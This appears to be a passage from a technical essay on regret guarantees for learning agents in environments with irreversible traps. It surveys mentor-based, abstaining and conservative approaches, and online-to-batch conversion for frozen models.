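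Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there is a world in which expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(D × S × A × T), provided that T is large enough and the world is not too small. With 10 states, 10 actions and a million steps, this lower bound is 1,500 for a diameter of 100 and 15,000 for a diameter of 10,000.

Even when the diameter is finite, an agent may not be able to undo a mistake within the run. Suppose the agent can fall into a pit and has a one in ten million chance of escaping at each step. The diameter is then at least ten million but still finite, so the world counts as communicating and has no traps in the formal sense. But an agent that falls in has less than a 10% chance of getting out within a million steps.

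An infinite diameter can also be harmless. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of Breakout, where a wall with a hole in its middle is a valid state that no player can reach from a full wall. UCRL2 assumes that unseen states are excellent, so it keeps trying to reach this one and its regret grows linearly.

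The paper's own algorithm, TUCRL, stops trying to reach an unseen state after enough failed attempts. With 10 states and 5 actions, the limit is about 141 tries of an action by the end of the owner's run. The abstract presents TUCRL as efficient in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, but its formal assumption is that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. This allows unreachable states but excludes traps.

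Other theorems replace the diameter with the bias span, which is the reward lost by starting in a bad state. The span also appears in Kosoy's bound for random worlds. It can be much smaller than the diameter, for example when a remote room is hard to leave but gives as much reward as everywhere else. A trap makes the span infinite because the loss keeps growing for as long as the agent stays there.

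Knowing the span in advance helps. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) studies the part of the regret bound that hardly grows with T. If the algorithm is given the span, this part is of order span × S²A. If it isn't, no algorithm can get below order span² × SA. With 10 states, 5 actions and a span of 100, these figures are 50,000 and 500,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the paper's algorithm for an unknown span, the term is of order span² × S³A, or 50 million. So an owner who can show beforehand how much reward the worst mistake could lose may get a far better guarantee.

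Kosoy objects that in bounds of this kind, the mistake that takes longest to repair determines the entire guarantee. If almost every error in a world takes two steps to repair but one takes 10,000, the world's diameter is at least 10,000, even if a sensible agent would never make that error. Kosoy calls reversible mistakes that take a long time to repair "quasi-traps", and suggests that bounds should depend on how common quasi-traps are along the best policy's path.

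The same remarks criticise optimism, the principle behind UCB1, R-MAX and UCRL2, which assumes untested options are good until evidence shows otherwise. Suppose a known action gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and an untested lever either gives 1 per step for ever or ends all reward. An optimistic agent pulls the lever. Over a million steps, it could gain 100,000 or lose 900,000 compared with the known action, so pulling is worthwhile only if the lever is more than 90% likely to be good. Kosoy proposes that an agent be optimistic when it can settle a question with little loss of reward, and pessimistic when settling it could lose a lot.

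### Counted as optimal in a trap

Asymptotic optimality requires no assumption about the environment because it doesn't count past losses. If an agent presses a button that permanently ends all reward, it still counts as optimal, because no policy could earn any reward from that point.

When Lattimore and Hutter introduced their definitions, they pointed out that an agent that actively chose a policy leading to an inescapable "hell" state would count as optimal once it arrived. They thought this problem was unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic worlds, including PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent jumps into a trap, as one reason theorists usually assume ergodic worlds.

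Jaksch and colleagues distinguish regret along the learner's own path from regret against the path the best policy would have taken. In the two-button problem, an agent that presses the wrong button has regret at only one step by the first measure, and a regret of one million by the second. Some papers use the first measure, so an owner should check which one a theorem bounds.

### An agent that must try everything

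Forward-looking guarantees overlook traps, and Leike and colleagues remark that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore them, since they might contain hidden treasure. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) turned this into a theorem about any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every world with computable probabilities.

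The theorem relies on the No Heaven assumption that, in the true world, the agent's value does not approach 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often.

Take a cleaning robot that regularly finds itself at the top of a staircase, and consider the plan "drive forward over the edge".

1. Suppose the robot carries out this plan only a limited number of times, perhaps never, and then avoids it for good.
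2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the robot drives over the edge once more. After that, every reward is 1 forever. This world is computable, so the robot must be asymptotically optimal there too.
3. The robot never drives over the edge again, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both worlds.
4. In the second world, each time the robot is one action away from completing the plan, it could have a value of 1. Its actual value does not approach 1, because of the No Heaven assumption. The shortfall therefore never vanishes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
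5. So the robot must carry out the plan infinitely often. Plans of several steps need an extra argument, because the rewards along the way may be low. The proof shows that the robot completes the first step infinitely often, then the first two, and so on up to the whole plan.
6. If each fall has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 falls is about one in 23,000. Its chance of surviving them all is zero.

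The same reasoning applies to any plan that a computer could carry out and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, every event either happens or "becomes inaccessible". An event is accessible if, in some situation that keeps recurring, a plan of fixed length would cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

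A slightly weaker version covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents. They must try everything in situations that take up a lasting share of their time, but may neglect rarer situations.

### How far the theorem reaches

The No Heaven assumption seems reasonable for most real tasks. Designers could break it by deciding to give the agent near-maximal reward forever and letting it recognise this. But the agent could then stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues say would basically amount to freezing its policy. They also report that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling and Inq, try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

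The size of the environment class matters more. The proof requires the agent to consider its second world possible, the one where one more fall leads to paradise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose designers have excluded such worlds, but that agent no longer has a guarantee in every computable world.

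The step from "inaccessible" to "incapacitated" is an interpretation, and I think it is the weakest part of the argument for ordinary machines.

A gate at the top of the stairs makes the fall inaccessible without making the robot any worse at cleaning. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. But they argue that almost any useful ability gives an advanced agent in the real world the means of self-destruction, and they draw a comparison with mental hospitals, which treat even pens as dangerous. The definition also counts destruction as inaccessible if the chance of a fatal fall shrinks towards zero over the years, even though the agent has lost no ability.

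The theorem is also a limit result, so it doesn't specify when the destruction would happen. An agent could put off exploring until long after the owner's run and keep its guarantee, like the player with a billion wasted plays. Inq's deliberate exploration is also very slow. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that the owner's agent will be destroyed, but it does show that asymptotic optimality in every computable world is a poor requirement for an agent that can be destroyed.

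Agents without that property may stop exploring, as Cohen and colleagues show with a small Bayesian example. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 either never pays or starts paying 1 per step at some unknown step. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest over the possible steps, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Testing action 1 at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never testing. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and another test is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then sticks to action 0. If action 1 starts paying at step 200, the agent loses half a unit per step from then on, or almost 500,000 in a run of about a million steps. Whether an agent stops exploring before something destroys it depends on its prior.

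### Worlds that people can repair

Many tasks come close to being recoverable because someone can repair the damage. The owner's agent makes a decision about every half-minute, so an eight-hour repair takes about 900 decisions. If every possible failure can be repaired in that time, 50 failures lose at most 45,000 units of reward, or 4.5% of the maximum. This calculation gives a tighter limit than UCRL2's bound would, but somebody has to limit the number of failures and show that all of them can be repaired. It also covers only what the reward measures, which may not include a customer's injury.

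Osband and Van Roy suggest dividing a continuing task into artificial episodes, such as one day for setting a power plant's production levels. This is sensible if today's decisions hardly affect tomorrow's options. But the plant doesn't reset between days, so a turbine the agent wrecks on Monday is still broken on Tuesday, and a bound that assumes a reset would not account for the damage.

### Practising in simulation

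In a simulator, the agent can press both buttons any number of times. Cohen and colleagues list simulated exploration among the established approaches to safety, with driving as the example. But practice helps only with the dangers that the simulator contains. If the simulator leaves out a trap that the deployed agent has a one-in-a-million chance of entering at each decision, the agent has a 63% chance of entering it within a million decisions.

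The simulator must also make a trap as damaging as it would be in reality. Suppose the agent practises in episodes of 1,000 steps, and a shortcut saves 5 units but carries a 0.5% chance of a crash that ends the episode. Halfway through an episode, a crash loses the agent about 500 units, so the expected loss is only 2.5 units and the agent learns to take the shortcut. Early in the owner's much longer run, the same risk has an expected loss of nearly 5,000 units.

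Plaut and colleagues doubt that practice is enough, because sufficiently general agents will meet new situations after deployment, where models often behave unpredictably. This objection is strong for an agent that deals with the public or the open internet, but weaker for one that controls a machine whose possible states engineers have already listed.

### Knowing the dangers in advance

Prior knowledge can make a class with traps learnable. Suppose the two buttons carry a label that takes ten steps to read and is accurate in both worlds. The agent reads it, presses the correct button and loses ten units in either world. If the label is wrong 1% of the time, however, expected regret rises to about 10,000.

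Kosoy makes the general point that some priors with traps are learnable because the agent can study its world safely and still find out which actions are irreversible. But checking whether a given prior has this property is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time for every case. Kosoy therefore suggested a more restricted scheme, in which every hypothesis comes with a list of actions known to be safe if that hypothesis is true:

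1. The agent takes only actions that are on the lists of all the hypotheses it still considers possible.
2. What it observes rules out some hypotheses.
3. Fewer hypotheses remain to object, so more actions may become available, and the agent repeats the process.

The designers can work out in advance whether the agent might run out of permitted actions. Kosoy left open what regret bounds the scheme would have.

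Other researchers assume more. Plaut and colleagues describe work in which the agent knows from the start exactly which actions cause catastrophe, and work in which it knows one fully safe policy and also gets regular resets. (They themselves prefer to let the agent ask a mentor.)

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) assumes that the agent knows the transition graph, which shows where each action can lead but not how likely each outcome is. Yu and Heidt argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions belongs to the multichain class, where an agent may get permanently stuck in a worse region. Their algorithm uses the graph to divide the environment into regions within which the agent can move freely, learns the best behaviour in each, and then learns which region to settle in. It finds a policy with the best long-run average reward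 after a finite time, but the theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

The graph would show an agent facing the two buttons that both choices are final, but not which one is rewarded, so the agent could still choose the wrong one. Yu and Heidt note that learning in such worlds may need data from several runs or from a simulator, since a single run may not visit every region that matters. Here, one run would have to press the left button and another the right, but the owner has only one run.

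## Choosing a guarantee when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent cannot learn by trial and error which of the two buttons ends all reward, so a guarantee that covers both worlds has to rely on something else. The owner may have someone the agent can ask, an action that never does harm, or an existing method that earns a known reward. Most of the theory concerns agents that can ask someone.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

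In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), like the earlier bound for an agent with a sane mentor, and explained how the agent decides when to ask. Each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. A suitable mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe.

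The agent samples hypotheses and discards unlikely ones as before, but it adds a safety check before each action. If any hypothesis it still holds gives the mentor no chance of taking that action in that state, the agent delegates to the mentor, then updates its beliefs based on what the mentor did and what happened.

Suppose the mentor always presses the correct button. Whichever button the agent prefers, the mentor would never press it under one of the agent's two hypotheses, so the agent delegates. It sees the mentor press the right button, concludes that it is in world B, and has lost nothing.

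The regret bound is much weaker than this. It multiplies (1 − γ)^(1/4) by an unstated number C and by

(N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1))^(1/4)

where N is the number of hypotheses, A the number of actions, ε a lower limit on the mentor's chance of taking a best action, and t roughly the most reward that a repairable mistake can lose. For the two buttons this factor is about 4, so at an effective horizon of one million the bound is about 128,000 × C. With five hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 10, the factor is 45, and the bound is vacuous unless C is below 0.7.

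The benchmark is the best policy for the true world, which may be far better than the mentor's. A mentor who picks safe actions almost at random is good enough, provided they always have some chance of picking a best action. Always delegating to this mentor would leave the agent with large regret. The theorem also limits the number of delegations. The limit grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), which is about 32 at a horizon of one million, before factors for N, A and ε.

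The theorem requires that the mentor never enters a trap, so it doesn't cover a mentor who presses the wrong button even 1% of the time. Suppose both hypotheses correctly include this error rate. Each then gives the mentor some chance of pressing either button, so both buttons pass the safety check. The agent presses the button that its sampled hypothesis favours without asking the mentor, and loses everything half the time. It would do better if the designers had wrongly recorded the mentor as perfect, because it would then ask and lose everything only 1% of the time.

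The designers have to fix γ in advance because the cutoff for discarding hypotheses depends on it, and that cutoff sets how much risk the agent accepts. A fatal mistake does proportionally more harm to a longer-lived agent, so the cutoff has to fall as γ rises, although a lower cutoff makes the agent ask more often. An agent tuned for a horizon of 10,000 decisions therefore accepts too much risk in a run of a million.

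### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues followed their theorem about self-destruction with Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee holds beliefs about every computable world and about the mentor's policy. Most of the time, it maximises expected reward. The more it expects to learn by watching the mentor for the next few steps, the more likely it is to defer. The formula for this probability is nearly the same as the one for Inq, which explores on its own.

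If the effective horizon stays bounded, then with probability 1 Mentee's chance of deferring goes to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof relies on Mentee having only a finite amount to learn, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a substantial amount. If it did, it would keep deferring and gain unlimited information. Once there is almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, Mentee can predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would notice if its own policy were worse.

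Neither guarantee gives a time by which it takes effect, and both cover only future reward. In the two-button example, Mentee has at most about a 64% chance under the formula of deferring to its mentor on the first step. In the remaining runs it chooses without knowing which button is right, so in at least one of the two worlds it presses the wrong one in at least 18% of all runs. The theorem still holds in those runs, because the mentor couldn't earn any reward after that press either. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly.

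In tests, Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and three exploring agents, Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, which would be 67,000 requests in the owner's run.

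The experiment shows that a mentor with no skill beyond avoiding traps can be enough. But the agent's prior was well suited to the task, since it covered exactly the kind of random movement the mentor used. Twenty runs are also too few to show that falls are rare, because an agent with a 10% chance of falling in each run would survive all 20 about 12% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues think a mentor who can recognise dangerous actions and block them as they arise is a better solution than Mentee, but they doubt that people can always recognise such actions. A person may never take some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when an agent begins it.

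### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

Both of these agents need a list of possible worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the list with a measure of similarity. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and

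Regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance

A small average risk is not enough when mistakes cannot be undone, because a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per decision makes a catastrophe likely over a million decisions. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not the average, to go to zero as the run length T grows. This is possible because the algorithm depends on T, asking about smaller differences from the start when the run is longer.

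The agent never observes its payoffs, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It can still learn under an assumption called local generalisation, which is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed L.

This assumption alone does not suffice. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, in each of which one of two actions is correct. With L = 1, a wrong action adds at most one in 20,000 to the chance of catastrophe, and half that on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. It has about a one in 77,000 chance of getting through the run without catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly have done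 so. Plaut and colleagues proved that for any agent that asks questions on a share of steps that goes to zero, there are worlds like this in which regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer.

The positive result adds that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. One version requires a finite Littlestone dimension d, the largest number of mistakes that the best learner could be forced to make if it saw the mentor's answer after every decision. The other requires a finite VC dimension, a looser measure of complexity, and situations that aren't too concentrated in a few places. The algorithm has two parts:

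- A standard online learner predicts the mentor's action, using answers to questions asked at random times.
- Before following the prediction, the agent looks for the nearest situation in which it has seen the mentor take that same action. If this is further away than a threshold, the agent asks.

With the two buttons, the agent always asks first, because it has no earlier answers to compare with.

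The proof multiplies two bounds. The learner bounds how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the threshold bounds the damage from each difference. Any wrong action the agent takes is one the mentor took in a nearby situation, so it adds at most L times the threshold to the chance of catastrophe. The hardest part of the proof is bounding how many questions the agent asks because of the threshold.

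### How many questions in a million decisions

If a situation has n dimensions, such as a temperature and a pressure for n = 2, the 2024 algorithm has regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and asks a number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues showed that the same construction works with any suitable online learner. The new exponents are −1/(2n+2) for regret and (2n+1)/(2n+2) for questions, so the agent asks less, but regret shrinks a little more slowly. Over a million decisions, without constants and logarithms:

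| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Regret, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.010 | 32,000 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.063 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 0.29 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The number of questions grows sublinearly in T in both cases, but with ten dimensions the agent asks about more than half of its decisions. The figures also omit some factors. In the 2025 regret bound, the logarithm alone multiplies the figures by about 14, which makes the bound vacuous in two or more dimensions.

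An owner who knows the run length can do better by choosing the settings directly. For a class with Littlestone dimension d, two of the 2025 theorems combine into a limit without hidden constants. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of causing one is at most

L × threshold × d × T / k

where k is the number of questions at random times. Take one dimension, situations at most one unit apart, L = 1 and d = 10. With k = 100,000 and a threshold of 0.0001, the agent differs from the mentor at most 100 times on average, and its chance of catastrophe is at most 1%. It asks about 120,000 questions, up to a constant factor. At a minute each, that is 2,000 hours of the mentor's time, or roughly one full-time job. But the questions arrive every four or five minutes, day and night, so the owner needs several people.

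With two dimensions, the threshold of 0.0001 allows for more questions than there are decisions. Raising it to 0.003 and asking at random on half of all decisions gives a limit of 6%, but the agent then asks roughly 720,000 questions. So the guarantee is practical only if very few measurements capture everything that matters for safety. Computation is another obstacle, because the 2024 algorithm may have to track up to (eT/d)^d candidate policies, which is about 10^18 for the owner's run with d = 3.

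Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that any algorithm with the catastrophe guarantee also has sublinear regret in reward in MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent transition probabilities. Regret here is measured against the path the mentor would have taken from the same start, so it includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. It is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which for the owner is at least 32,000 units before constants and logarithms.

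The agent needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will treat a dangerous case as familiar, and the agent won't ask for help. They argue that detecting unfamiliar situations is easier than building a full description of the world, but call the task "far from trivial".

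### Paying for advice and correcting it

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that can pay for a language model's advice. Under the cautious version of its rule, the agent buys advice only if the estimated benefit, minus a margin for error, is at least the price. The theorem limits the gain missed at each step to twice the margin. With a margin of 0.01, the missed gain could still total 20,000 over the owner's run. The paper notes that the theorem does not bound regret in total reward.

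This rule is unsuitable where there are traps. The margin is widest in unfamiliar situations, so the agent is least likely to buy advice in the situations where Plaut and colleagues' agent would always ask. If a wrong action could be fatal, the rule should compare the price with the highest plausible benefit of advice, not the lowest.

Mentors can also be wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a regret bound for an agent that buys experts' answers and learns to correct them. The bound includes the losses from buying the wrong answers and from poor corrections early on. It assumes that, for each expert, one fixed linear rule gives the best correction in every context. The method could help an owner whose mentor always errs in the same direction, but an agent that is still learning the corrections shouldn't apply them to a decision that could be fatal.

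### Doing nothing when nobody can answer

An owner who can't keep someone available to help the agent may still have a harmless default action. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the agent either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or follows a pretrained policy, which earns at most 1 per step but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial in one central, familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

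Caution is necessary when the average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, because an agent that always acts on its first step can then have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very far from the familiar one, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret, however cautious it is. Suppose all situations in the owner's run lie a million units away, L = 1, and acting is either always worth 1 or always disastrous. An agent that tries acting once could lose almost a million, and one that never tries could miss out on a million. As in the two-button problem, the agent learns nothing by abstaining.

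Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where it lacks conclusive evidence that acting is harmful. The radius of the region grows with the run length, because a longer run can tolerate a larger mistake. Regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Like all their results, it also requires a harmless default, which stopping may be for a warehouse robot but is not for an aircraft in flight.

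### A floor under total reward

Some owners already have a method that works and want a learning agent never to fall far behind it. Liaw and Plaut cite a line of bandit research, including a 2016 paper by Wu and others, that requires an agent's reward to stay above a fixed baseline. In a conservative bandit, the agent has to satisfy, at every step t,

Total reward up to step t ≥ (1 − α) × baseline reward per step × t

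where α is the share of the baseline that the owner is willing to risk. With a baseline of 0.5 per step and α = 10%, the floor rises by 0.45 per step. Each baseline play therefore adds 0.05 to the agent's surplus. A play on an untested machine that pays nothing uses up 0.45, so in the worst case the agent needs nine baseline plays for every test. In general it needs (1 − α)/α.

The floor delays learning. To test another machine 2,500 times when it cannot rule out that the machine pays nothing, the agent needs up to 22,500 baseline plays. If the other machine is better by 0.1, those plays increase regret by up to 2,250. With α = 1%, the limits rise to 247,500 plays and about 24,750 in added regret. These are upper limits because the agent can test faster once the new machine has started to pay. The extra regret is still roughly inversely proportional to α, which agrees with Liaw and Plaut's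 account of this literature.

They also point out that such guarantees generally assume a limit on the damage done in any one step. A trap breaks this assumption. After 100,000 baseline plays with α = 10%, the agent's total reward is 5,000 above the floor. If the agent then pulls a lever that ends all reward, the total falls below the floor about 11,000 steps later and never recovers. The floor protects the owner from a learner that wastes too much reward on tests, but the owner still needs a mentor or a harmless default if a single test can be fatal.

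### Comparing the options

| Approach | What the owner must know or establish | Kind of guarantee | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | γ, a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and a mentor who never enters traps | Regret bound at a fixed γ, with an unstated constant | The agent may take a fatal action without asking |
| Mentee | Priors that give the true world and the mentor's policy some probability | Limit | The agent may never match the mentor (and it can enter traps even if the assumption holds) |
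| Asking in unfamiliar situations | The run length, a simple class containing the mentor's policy, and a sound measure of similarity | Finite-time, with some constants unstated | The agent acts alone in a dangerous situation that looks familiar |
| Abstaining | A harmless default, a situation where acting is beneficial, and gradual changes in reward | Regret that grows more slowly than the run length | One action can cause an unlimited loss |
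| Conservative bandit | The baseline's reward and the most that one step can lose | A floor at every step | One trap can break the floor for good |

For a run of a million decisions, the most useful theorem is the one for agents that ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations, if one or two measurements describe the danger and the mentor is always available. If the mentor works only in the daytime, the agent could abstain in unfamiliar situations at night and ask about them in the morning. Liaw and Plaut mention the need to act safely until help arrives, but the theorems above cover asking and abstaining separately, so the combination would need its own proven bound.

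## Matching a guarantee for a learner to a model that no longer learns

A regret bound describes an agent that keeps adjusting as results come in, but a large AI model usually has fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) once it is deployed. Learning theory can still apply to it in two ways. First, a classic theorem converts regret during training into expected error afterwards. Second, the model can respond to the results it has read so far, which may amount to learning during the run.

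### Which models still learn after release

Developers adjust a frontier model's weights in large batches before release and freeze them at deployment, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. A user's praise for an answer does not change the weights. Freezing them protects the model for now. If every conversation updated the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its earlier training.

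Much of the 2026 work on models that keep learning leaves their weights unchanged. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context, the text a model receives when it answers. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes the question in its title as still undecided. The study wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models and followed them through 20 to 100 later updates. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could mostly just recite it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

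*Learning, Fast and Slow* combines both routes. It treats the context as "fast" weights that absorb the details of a task and the parameters as "slow" weights that change less. Compared with reinforcement learning on the parameters alone, the method needed as little as a third of the data and caused less forgetting.

Forgetting matters for safety because a model's safety training is stored in the same weights that continual learning would overwrite, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out.

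Weights also change when a developer releases a new version or an owner retrains an open model, but they stay fixed between updates. Narrower systems, such as bandit algorithms that choose adverts, often keep learning after deployment, so regret bounds apply to them directly.

A frozen model with no memory repeats its mistakes. The Oxford group gives the example of a coding assistant that makes the same error however often its users correct it. If such an error occurs in 1% of decisions and loses one unit each time, regret grows by 10,000 per million decisions for as long as the model is in use.

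### From regret in training to error in use

Suppose a learner sorts invoices into "pay" and "query". It applies its current rule to each new invoice, is told whether the answer was right, and adjusts the rule. After a million invoices it has used up to a million different rules. The owner wants to freeze one of them and know how often it will be wrong.

Online-to-batch conversion answers this question. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, and Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, both build on the same simple argument:

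1. The learner fixes each rule before it sees the next invoice, so that invoice is a fair test of the rule. The expected loss on it equals the rule's true error rate.
2. Adding these up, the learner's expected total loss equals the expected sum of the true error rates of all its rules.
3. Regret limits how far the total can exceed that of the best single rule.
4. If the owner freezes one of the rules at random, its expected error is the average of all of them.

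With T examples, this gives

Expected error of the frozen rule ≤ error of the best rule + expected regret(T) / T

If the best rule is wrong on 2% of invoices and the learner's expected regret over a million invoices is 10,000 errors, the frozen rule will be wrong on at most 3% on average. An asymptotic guarantee for the learner would not give such a bound.

The textbook also has a version that limits the average error of the rules from a single training run. This version holds with probability at least 1 − δ and adds 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T) to the right-hand side. For a million examples and δ = 5%, the extra term is about 0.0054, which raises the limit from 3% to about 3.5%.

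Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues make the result more useful by replacing the regret bound with the learner's measured loss. If the learner got 28,000 of its million invoices wrong, then with 95% probability the average error of its rules is at most 2.8% plus about 0.25%. This bound holds for any learning algorithm, including one whose regret bound is vacuous.

There are two alternatives to freezing a rule at random. If the loss is convex in the rule (so that the loss of a blend of two rules is never more than the average of their losses), the owner can freeze the average of all the rules. The loss is not convex in this way for neural networks. For general losses, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues score each rule by its loss on the examples that came after it, plus a penalty that is larger when there are fewer of those examples, and freeze the rule with the lowest score. This requires a larger safety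 margin than freezing at random, but the margin is still under 0.03 at a million examples.

The same reasoning applies to the 60% and 50% slot machines, where UCB1's bound of 1,106 over a million plays is 0.0011 per play. If the owner picks one of those plays at random and uses its machine from then on, the chance that it is the worse machine is at most 1.1%. Over the next million plays, the owner loses either nothing or 100,000, and at most 1,106 on average. If UCB1 kept learning instead, its bound would rise by about 55 over those plays.

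### One source of data, before and after

The conversion requires that the training examples be independent draws from one distribution and that the frozen rule be used on data from that same distribution. It therefore loses the generality of many regret bounds for this kind of learner, which hold for any sequence of examples, even one that an opponent chooses.

The first condition fails, for example, when the correct answer is "pay" for 1,000 invoices in a row, then "query" for the next 1,000, and so on. A learner that repeats the last correct answer is wrong once in 1,000 invoices. But at any moment its rule is either "always pay" or "always query", and once frozen, either rule is wrong half the time. The measured loss of 0.1% depends on the learner's ability to adapt, which freezing removes.

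An agent that acts can break the second condition by itself. Imagine an agent that learned to copy a skilled operator, and so trained only on situations that the operator got into. Once frozen, it errs in one decision out of 1,000 in those situations. Any error takes it somewhere the operator never went, where it knows nothing and goes on erring. The conversion would give an error rate of 0.1%, but what happens depends on how long the agent runs without a restart:

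| Decisions between restarts | Average share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

This example is extreme, since real agents can often recover, but the training data don't show whether they can. AISI raises the same difficulty about reinforcement learning, where the data the model receives shift as its policy improves. People may also react to the agent. For example, criminals find out which payments a frozen fraud filter lets through, so the payments it receives next year will differ from those it was trained on.

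If the task restarts, the conversion works again, with a whole episode as one example. Regret over K episodes adds up the shortfall of the policy used in each, measured over the states that policy itself reaches. A policy drawn at random from the K used therefore falls short by regret/K per episode on average. UCBVI's measured regret on RiverSwim is less than 0.25 per ten-step episode, but its regret bound is as vacuous per episode as for the whole run. The conversion doesn't help the owner in the test case, whose single run never restarts.

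Even where both conditions hold, online training gives only an average-case bound, so single errors remain possible, as AISI notes. AISI also notes that some proposed training schemes would ensure a property such as honesty in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. With ε = 0.1%, the owner's run would contain about 1,000 exceptions. AISI asks whether something like online training could run during use, on the actions a model is considering rather than those it has taken.

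### Learning inside the context window

A model with frozen weights can still learn. UCB1's code never changes either, and it learns only by keeping a count and an average for each machine and using them to choose. Similarly, a language model can read a record of its earlier choices and their results before making the next one, which researchers call in-context learning. A frozen model that reads its history is therefore a policy whose regret can be measured like any other's.

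In practice, the model's memory is limited. If each decision and its result take 50 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), a context window of one million tokens holds the last 20,000 decisions. Over a million plays on the 60% and 50% machines, a UCB1 player who forgot everything after every 20,000 plays would have a regret bound of about 39,600, compared with 1,106 with full memory. For two machines, a short summary solves this, because the player only needs four numbers, the plays and wins on each machine. Summaries are much harder to design when the agent rarely meets the same situation twice.

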